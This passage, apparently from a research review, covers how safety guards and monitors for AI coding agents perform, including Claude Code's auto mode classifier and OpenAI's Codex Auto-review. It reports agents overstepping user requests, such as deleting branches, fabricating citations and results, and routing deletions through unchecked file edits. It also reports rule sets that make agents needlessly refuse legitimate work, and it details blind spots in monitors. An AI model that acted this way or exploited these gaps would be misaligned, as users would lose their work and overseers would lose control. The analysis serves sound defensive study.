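HealGuard flagged 95 (17.4%) of the 545 recorded repairs after which the program passed its test. Some of those flags were justified. In the cases the researchers inspected, the repair had deleted a cache file, started another program or switched off later safety checks. Every test case included a protected operation, so the rate would be lower in programs that seldom use one.

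### How false alarms add up over a task

A false positive rate that looks negligible for one action can matter a great deal over a long task. If a guard wrongly flags each acceptable action with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* acceptable actions is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For the two rates from Claude Code, this gives:

| Acceptable actions checked | *f* = 0.4% | *f* = 8.5% |
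|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 100 | 33% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 98% | Almost 100% |

A guard that ends a task the first time it flags an action would, with a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, stop a third of 100-action tasks in which the agent does nothing wrong. Reducing that share to 5% would require a rate of about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 actions. A guard that returns the flagged action to the agent can tolerate a much higher rate, because most false alarms then lead only to a retry.

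In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the shop's guard wrongly flags a refund because it includes postage, it will flag every other refund that does. False alarms then cluster, so fewer tasks are affected than the formula predicts, but those tasks get several alarms each and retrying is less likely to help.

### How many alarms are right when faults are rare?

Let *q* be the share of actions that are dangerous and *m* the guard's miss rate. The share of alarms that are right is

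*q*(1 − *m*) / (*q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the guard catches about 41.5 of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags about 39.8 safe ones, so only about half of its alarms are right. The table compares this with two alternatives:

| Guard and number of dangerous actions | Dangerous actions caught | Safe actions flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
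|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, 50 in 10,000 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 51% |
| First stage only, 50 in 10,000 | 46.7 | 845.8 | 5% |
| Both stages, 5 in 10,000 | 4.2 | 40.0 | 9% |

Roughly half of a guard's alarms are right when its false positive rate equals the share of all actions that it correctly flags as dangerous. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the false positive rate must be below one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be right.

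If an employee reviews every alarm at £4 each, as in the earlier refund calculation, the two-stage guard costs about £325 in reviews per 10,000 actions, and the first stage alone costs about £3,570. Using the first stage alone therefore costs £3,245 more and catches about five more dangerous actions, at roughly £620 each. Dropping the second stage is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does more damage than that on average and the employee recognises it.

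### AgentGuard: safer, but quicker to give up

An agent can also become too cautious without a guard blocking anything. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a different system from the 2025 one of the same name, gives a coding agent rules derived from earlier failures. It adds instructions rather than intercepting actions, so it is not strictly a guard, but it involves the same trade-off.

Dai and Wang condensed 461 recorded failures into 15 rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what to avoid, what to do instead and any exception. One rule, for example, is to fix the program rather than change a failing test, unless the task requires changing the test. The agent loads only the rules that suit its current work.

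In a test, Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without them. Every task combined legitimate work with one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file.

| Share of 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something abnormal, such as exceeding the task's scope | 69.0% | 26.7% |
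| Agent handled the troublesome step correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The 7-point fall in completed legitimate work is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the true effect could be zero or substantial. The 19.3-point rise in needless refusals is much clearer, with an interval of 12.7 to 26.7 points. The three human reviewers, who could tell which runs had used the rules, judged that the rules had prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 of the 300 runs and caused a loss of legitimate work in 55.

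The balance would probably be worse in ordinary use, because every test task contained a troublesome step for the rules to prevent. On tasks without one, the rules would help less, and the agent might still refuse legitimate work.

The rules added very little expense or delay. The average cost of a run rose from $0.158 to $0.162, and its average length from 93.3 to 97.0 seconds. Abandoned work was by far the larger drawback.

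### Blocking an action because something has changed

Some false alarms arise because the system has changed since the agent last looked at it. For example, the customer might update the phone number on the £48 order after the billing agent reads it but before the refund goes through. The change is harmless, but a guard may still treat the agent's information as out of date.

Zheng and colleagues compared three guards on changes like this. A global epoch guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. A version guard blocks it if the record the agent read has changed. A predicate guard blocks it only if a condition for the action no longer holds, for example because the shop has already refunded the order. The first two guards would block the refund because of the new phone number, but the third would not.

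In scripted tests on a real database, the results were:

| The guard blocks if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely, all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anything has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three guards allowed an unsafe change to the database in these tests, and all had median times of 0.10 to 0.19 ms, including the write. The choice between them therefore depends on false alarms and the effort of listing the conditions rather than delay.

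The 80% reflects the mix of changes in the tests, where four fifths of the changes touched the record the agent had read. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues had 16 other programs write to the database and varied the share of those writes that were harmless. As that share rose from 10% to 70%, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. The guard was the same throughout, so a false positive rate measured on a quiet system may be far too low for a busy one.

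The predicate guard avoids false alarms only by relying on a complete list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that were not on its list, such as an approval that had expired. The predicate guard let all five through, while the other two guards each stopped three. They then closed one of these gaps, in which another program starts to depend on a file just before an agent deletes it. The repaired check made the two programs take turns and looked for new dependants before the deletion. The median time for a deletion rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 ms.

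### Do formal monitors fire on 29.3% of harmless runs?

Zheng and colleagues compare their results with formal monitors, which they say fire on 29.3% of benign runs. That figure comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) and applies to a narrower case than Zheng and colleagues suggest.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules in a form of temporal logic, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion. They then ran a monitoring program on recordings of GPT-4o agents from the AgentDojo benchmark. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of runs where an attack had succeeded and in 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123). Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for the second rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. The monitor only read recordings, so the 29.3% is a rate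 of alarms, not of failed tasks.

Most of the false alarms occurred because the recordings contained no user approvals. In AgentDojo, the user states the task once and the agent then works alone. A rule that requires approval before each payment therefore fires on every payment, and the rules for other risky actions have the same problem. At least one of the five rules fired in 79.2% of the harmless runs in banking but in only 11.1% in travel, where agents seldom pay or send anything.

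In τ-bench's customer-service tasks, by contrast, agents have to ask for approval before they change anything, and 52.5% of the recordings contain an approval before the change. The same rules might raise fewer false alarms there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks for testing detection.

A more specific rule reduced false alarms even on the AgentDojo recordings. It flags a payment only if the recipient has not appeared in the account's earlier records. In banking, the general payment rule raised false alarms in 44.0% of harmless runs and the specific rule in 24.0%, but the share of successful attacks caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because it flags only payments that the general rule also flags.

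Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions. The 29.3% rate is good evidence that broad rules cause many false alarms when the monitor has no record of approvals, but it is not typical of formal monitors.

### When people stop reading the alarms

A person who reviews mostly false alarms has little reason to examine the next alarm closely. The best evidence for this comes from a related situation, where people approve a coding agent's commands one by one.

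In an experiment by Anthropic, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to a summary by Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not change with session length, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In everyday use, people approve 97% of permission prompts.

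Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with its own classifier. The prompts also covered ordinary commands, not just those a guard had flagged, and general tiredness may explain part of the decline. But a guard that raises many false alarms similarly gives its reviewer a long series of requests that are nearly all harmless.

This can make a more sensitive guard less effective. Suppose a reviewer stops 17% of flagged dangerous actions when alarms are rare and 5% when alarms are frequent. In the earlier example with 50 dangerous actions, the two-stage guard flags 41.5 of them and the reviewer stops about seven. The first stage alone flags 46.7, but the reviewer stops only about two.

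The experiment did not measure how often people switch a guard off, though the incentive to do so is similar. An operator can reduce that incentive by having the guard return doubtful actions to the agent first, so that a person reviews only those that remain unresolved. If one rule causes many of the false alarms, as the payment rule did in the banking tests, making it more specific removes much less protection than disabling the guard.

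## How well does a guard work in wide use? The case of Claude Code

Anthropic built auto mode for users of its coding agent, Claude Code, who had stopped reading permission prompts. The agent originally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and some turned the prompts off. In auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides instead of the user.

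Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Its users give it more varied work than any benchmark does, but most of the published results come from Anthropic.

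### One request, three routes

Suppose a developer at the shop tells Claude Code to "clean up my old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches are only on the developer's computer, while others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent reads a file that lists the branches, removes the old ones from the list, and writes a command that deletes every branch on the server whose name fits a pattern.

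The software first compares each action with the developer's own rules, which can forbid it, allow it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule that would allow almost everything, such as one that approves all Python programs, because harmful commands could then bypass the classifier. If no rule applies, the three actions take different routes:

1. The read goes ahead at once, because an allowlist covers tools that cannot change anything.
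2. The edit also goes ahead, because the file is inside the project, where version control lets the developer restore earlier versions.
3. The deletion goes to the classifier, as do most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons step by step before giving a verdict. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first one's processing.

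In this case the classifier should block the deletion. Anthropic lists almost the same incident among those auto mode is meant to stop. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

The classifier's instructions include more than twenty block rules, such as one against mass deletion of cloud storage, and a description of the servers and services that the user trusts. By default, only the project folder and the code repositories connected to it count as trusted. The classifier may therefore block a routine upload to a company's own storage until someone adds that storage to the description. If a check produces no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

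### Why the classifier reads so little

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. The software withholds the agent's prose, which could persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and tool results, which may contain planted instructions.

Leaving out the agent's prose and the tool results also improved the classifier's verdicts on Anthropic's test set of overstepping actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it did not read their requests.

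The drawback is that the classifier has few facts to check an action against. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March and has since supplied some of the missing facts. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public.

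The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate check scans them for planted instructions. That check can add a warning for the agent but does not withhold the results.

### Checking delegated work

Claude Code can give part of a job to a sub-agent, which receives its assignment as a user message. If the main agent told a sub-agent to delete the branches on the server, a classifier that read only the sub-agent's conversation would mistake this for the user's request. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the sub-agent starts, when it can still compare the assignment with what the user wrote, and can refuse it.

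While the sub-agent works, its actions go through the same checks as the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because something the sub-agent read may have misled it. This review can only attach a warning to the sub-agent's report. Newer versions of Claude Code also review messages between agents before delivering them. The frameworks tested in *AgentLeak* lacked this interception point.

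### What follows a denial

When the classifier blocks the deletion, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. It might delete only the branches on the developer's own computer, or ask which ones the developer meant. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. In most sessions the reason is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". That is less informative than the notices that worked best in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which identified the failed condition and the value found.

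After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, it ended the run if nobody was there to ask. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the limit no longer stops a stuck agent working unattended.

### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before its release:

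| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms because constant interruptions would lead users to go back to running without a guard. As Anthropic points out, whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would do otherwise. The guard is a large improvement on having no checks, but it is probably less safe than reading every command carefully.

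The 17% is 9 of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new cases.

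### When the guard misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for a project. The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server, and the classifier treated the clean-up request as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

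This is hard to fix because the classifier has to let users authorise risky actions. If it ignored consent, a developer who wanted a force-push could never get one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The current rules define consent more narrowly. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. Anthropic's configuration guide divides the block rules into soft ones, which a specific request can override, and hard ones, which it can't. The hard rules include one against sending private data to outsiders.

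Users can also forbid actions in advance. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until a later message lifts the ban. But it finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If this removes the message, the classifier no longer enforces the ban. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a fixed rule.

*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, illustrates how much the user's words matter to auto mode. The researchers used instructions to make the agent propose particular tool calls. Auto mode denied some of the calls when the instructions were in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation, but allowed all of them when the same instructions were in the user's message. That is roughly how auto mode should treat a user who means what they say, but it gives little protection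 from a user who asks for the wrong thing.

### August: are people any better?

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with the permission prompts it would replace. In the first comparison, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and at some point in each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. As mentioned earlier, they refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Counts from Anthropic show how the two sets of verdicts overlapped:

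| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The experiment is strong evidence that people who click through routine prompts will miss a dangerous one. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own work, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk. It also doesn't test the classifier's main weakness, which is mistaking something the user said for consent, because the dangerous commands were planted and the testers had presumably said nothing that could be misread that way. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

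For the second comparison, in May and June 2026, Anthropic took sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

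This comparison is more realistic than the tester study because it uses real sessions, but users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends. Such habits would lead to more serious harm in the manual group even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

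The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often sessions were flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. The reported percentages would then mean about 6 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 under manual approval and about 7 in auto mode, which reverses the ranking. The rating model also had to judge what the user had asked for. If it misreads consent in the same way as the classifier, it will miss some of the harm that the classifier let through.

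The third comparison was between auto mode and an improved version. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository and how it may share data. Apollo then tested the new version, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On those, it caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

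Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence that the improvement generalizes. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use and doesn't replace the 17% from March. The August results don't include a new miss rate for real overstepping or a new false positive rate, so it is unclear whether the stronger classifier also blocks more legitimate work.

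### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode that April on 128 requests they had written, whose limits were easy to overstep. The requests covered four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. A typical request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Fixed rules determined which job this covered, and the cluster also held jobs with very similar names that the agent had to leave alone. Some requests were even vaguer, such as one saying only that a stale job "could use attention".

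Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers with simulated tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and another Claude model judged whether each one stayed within the request. A human checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| | Overstepping actions that went ahead | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
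| File edits it never received | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The 81% therefore combines two faults. In 64 cases the classifier examined the action and wrongly allowed it. In the other 51 it did not check the action, because the agent edited a file inside the project, which auto mode permits without a check. When the agent could not find the command it expected for deleting stored files, it opened the project file that recorded them and removed the entries. It was not trying to evade the guard. Anthropic leaves such edits unchecked because version control can reverse them, but that does not help much if other software acts on the file before anyone looks.

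Ji and colleagues stress that their results do not contradict the 17% that Anthropic reported. Part of the gap comes from the unchecked edits, although the classifier missed 70% even with those excluded. Most of the rest probably comes from how similar the right and wrong targets were. For instance, the user owned the job called job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The classifier often couldn't tell whose job it was because it couldn't read the list of jobs that the agent had fetched. In Anthropic's set, by contrast, the overstepping had been conspicuous enough for someone to notice.

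The miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Tasks that involved deleting stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the miss rate would be 37 of 58, or 64%. Because the test was designed around unclear permission, its miss rate doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, where most requests don't have a similar but forbidden target next to the permitted one.

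The test is still a fair challenge to Anthropic's account of the design, because two of the four kinds of task closely match Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode blocks. In one, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. In the other, the agent deletes too many branches. In the stress test, 17 of 32 overstepping job cancellations and 17 of 22 overstepping branch deletions went ahead.

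The classifier also seems to have responded more to how dangerous the setting looked than to what the user had permitted. When Ji and colleagues moved the tasks from a low-risk setting to a high-risk one, such as live services, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without permission checks. With only one run of each task, this difference could easily be due to chance.

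Anthropic has changed auto mode since then. The classifier now runs by default on the newer Claude Sonnet 5, and the block rules cover changes to a shared cluster that go beyond the job the user named. Edits to certain sensitive project files, such as those that configure Claude Code, now go to the classifier. Edits to ordinary project files still do not, so the agent could still remove entries from a list of stored files without any check.

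### Commands that hide what they do

Even when a command reaches the classifier, its text may not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears temporary files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command removes only the temporary files in one project but also removes the source code in another.

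They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. In one of them, a deployment tool also overwrote part of the program's source code. Auto mode let it run because the user had asked for that tool. On SABER, a broader benchmark of development tasks with hidden dangers, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm.

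Wu and colleagues used the official Claude Code program, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Their results are therefore evidence about auto mode's design and rules rather than about how the product performs with Anthropic's own models.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own guard, Caper, and kept the same two models. Caper runs each command in an isolated container and records what it changes. A language model compares those changes with the user's request, and the software either keeps them or restores the earlier state. This cut the share of tasks ending in harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions of the hidden-tool tasks, compared with 3.9% for the classifier. The method works only for effects that the software can reverse, so the researchers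 disconnected the container from the network. Caper therefore can't test commands that have to send an email or a payment.

### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI added a similar guard to its coding agent Codex in April 2026, but Codex starts in a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can work without asking permission. By default, it can read files, edit the project and run commands there, without network access. To do anything else, it must request permission, and a second agent reviews the request in place of the user.

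Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and requested permission for 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

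| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the guard checks | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
| What it reads | User messages, tool calls, project instructions | User messages, tool calls, tool results, the agent's visible updates |
| When repeated denials stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
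| Published rate of denials in normal work | 0.4% of ordinary tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Published miss rate for overstepping | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last two rows don't show which guard is better. Requests to leave a sandbox are riskier on average than ordinary tool calls, so we should expect a higher denial rate. Some of those denials may also have been right, because OpenAI compared the reviewer with users, who approve things they shouldn't. The miss rates come from different kinds of cases, and synthetic overstepping may be easier to recognise than real overstepping.

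OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts itself, according to *Auto-review*. It could in principle find out who owns a job before approving its cancellation, but text planted in a tool result can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

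The sandbox gives firm protection against harm outside the project, because the software enforces the boundary whatever either model decides. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires its own staff to use the sandbox and also restricts which websites Codex can reach. But actions inside the sandbox don't go to the reviewer, so an agent could wreck the project's files with a shell command that auto mode would have checked. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harmful actions in their tests would never have reached it.

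The two products have met in one test, which Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs in July. It covered only planted instructions, with 72 scenarios run ten times each:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no guard | Attacks that succeeded, with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude with auto mode did better, but nearly all of the difference came from the agents' models. Claude resisted almost every attack unaided, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about two thirds, so the test is better evidence that Auto-review works than that auto mode does. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI release, on 5 August, gave its guard safer review settings for models with strong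 hacking skills, so the 5.83% may already be out of date.

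## Which faults do guards miss, and why?

Guards miss some faults because the action never reaches them. Claude Code's classifier missed others because it misread what the user had agreed to. Even a guard that reads every step of a task can miss a fault if it judges a step before the evidence is complete, makes the same mistake as the agent, or accepts the fault because it looks like normal work. The operator may never find out, because a poor test can make a guard that detects almost nothing look effective.

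### Judging before the evidence is complete

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, built a guard for agents that do research on their own, from idea to finished paper. Such agents may tune a method on the test data, cite papers that don't exist or report results they never obtained. In 300 runs without the guard, the researchers' software found an average of 13.2 such violations per run, and only one run had none.

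The guard reads the run in segments while the agent works. A language model, GLM-5.3, keeps notes on the task's goals, its constraints and the results so far, and answers a fixed list of questions about each plan, experiment, claim and use of a source. Once it has enough evidence of a violation, it passes the finding to a rule-based program, the Supervisor, which gives the agent feedback at the next opportunity.

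The agent keeps working in the meantime, so the guard delays only the end of the run. When the agent tries to finish, the Supervisor keeps the session open until the model has read the remaining steps. The agent must then correct any further violations, within limits on time and the number of rounds. This last check matters because misreported results and inflated claims about the work's contribution made up 57.6% of the violations in the unguarded runs, and an agent commits most of these when it writes up its work.

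Siow and colleagues tested the guard by rerunning 20 tasks with three agents and comparing these 60 runs with earlier unguarded ones. The average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4, a 36.8% drop. In total there were 328 fewer violations, and 198 of that reduction came from invented citations, misrepresented sources and misreported results. A more thorough version of the guard software counted the violations by reading the finished runs, so the counts leave out anything both versions miss. In runs annotated by human experts, the thorough version found 83.3% of the violations they had marked.

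In 8 of the 60 pairs, the guarded run ended with more violations than the unguarded one. The researchers traced the cause of all 67 violations left in those eight runs:

| Cause | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The guard did not detect the violation | 85.1% | 57 |
| The guard detected it, but time ran out before the feedback reached the agent | 10.4% | 7 |
| The agent received the feedback but repaired the violation only partly | 4.5% | 3 |

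The guard had done worst in these runs, so undetected violations may be less dominant in the other 52 runs. The agents seldom ignored the feedback, unlike some agents at Meta, so better detection would have helped most.

One reason guards miss violations is that some are visible only to someone who reads the whole run. Suppose an agent trains ten versions of a model and reports the best score as if it had trained only one. Both training ten versions and reporting a score are normal, so the guard has to connect the two to see the violation. But it may have read the other nine results hundreds of steps before the agent writes its report. Its notes help only if they contain the right details, which it had to choose before it was clear what would matter. The shop has the same problem if its guard checks each payment separately, because it could approve five £96 refunds for one order when each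 is below the £100 cap.

The version that reads finished runs found 38.9% of the violations that experts had marked when it read segment by segment. When a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also searched the whole run for omissions, the system found 83.3%, while its precision fell only from 93.2% to 87.1%. With the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna as the second model, it found only about 54%. The improvement therefore came from both a capable second model and the complete record, and the runtime guard has neither.

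A guard that waits for more evidence will detect more, but its feedback will come later. A research agent can still use late feedback to revise its paper at the end of the run, but a payment agent will have already sent the money. Guards such as DreamGuard try to avoid this tradeoff by estimating where a task is heading, but they can only use warning signs that appear early.

### When the guard makes the agent's mistake

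A guard often runs on the same model as the agent, or on a similar one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) expresses the cost of this in a simple formula. Let *q* be the share of faults that the guard would catch if its mistakes had nothing to do with the agent's, and let ρ be the probability that the cause of the agent's fault affects the guard too. The guard then catches a share of

*q*(1 − ρ).

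A guard that would otherwise catch 80% of faults catches only 40% if half of them have a cause that it shares.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six open models that answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Every model also judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it itself. This comparison accounts for differences in how lenient the models are and how convincing their mistakes are.

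A model's bias toward its earlier answer does not fully explain this. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. Repeated feedback also helped little. When a model used its own verdicts to revise its answers over five rounds, at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers in any dataset ended up right.

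Asking the model a narrower question worked better. In the researchers' method, the model identifies a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, such as which side of the body a finding is on. It then examines that detail without seeing either answer, and the result decides whether its answer is accepted. This method's share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best method that simply judged the problem afresh. This is like looking up the price on the order instead of asking a model whether £480 seems reasonable.

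Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge. They defined the gain from a check as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a check by a model of another family. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the answers that pass the check and all answers, so if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers that pass are right, the gain is 15 points. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

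Stronger models were better at checking answers from other model families but no better at improving their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger models already check their work while solving a problem, as Qwen3 models did in 96% of their answers. Checks helped more with Sudoku and mathematics than with factual questions, where judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

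A model also judges its own work more leniently in the conversation where it produced that work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate software patches (small changes to a program). In a new conversation, the ratings separated correct patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed planted instructions.

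Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the leniency seems to come from the code's position in the conversation. Giving the guard a separate conversation, as Claude Code does with its classifier, should prevent most of it. A separate conversation does not remove shared blind spots, since the models in Jin and colleagues' tests also judged their answers in new conversations.

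A strong model could look biased toward its own work just because its answers are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies of this preference did not separate it from quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that the preference was often justified. But when a model's own answer was wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer it anyway, though longer reasoning reduced this tendency. The two experiments described above largely avoid confusing bias with quality, because Jin and colleagues compared only wrong answers and Khullar and colleagues changed where the model rated the work.

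### How much does a second guard add?

If two guards make their mistakes independently, the probability that both miss a fault is the product of their miss rates. Two guards that each miss 10% would together miss only 1%. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this assumption with AgentTrust's rules and four language models acting as judges. They assessed 1,119 actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. For two typical pairs, the miss rates were:

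| Pair | Each alone | Together, if independent | Together, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
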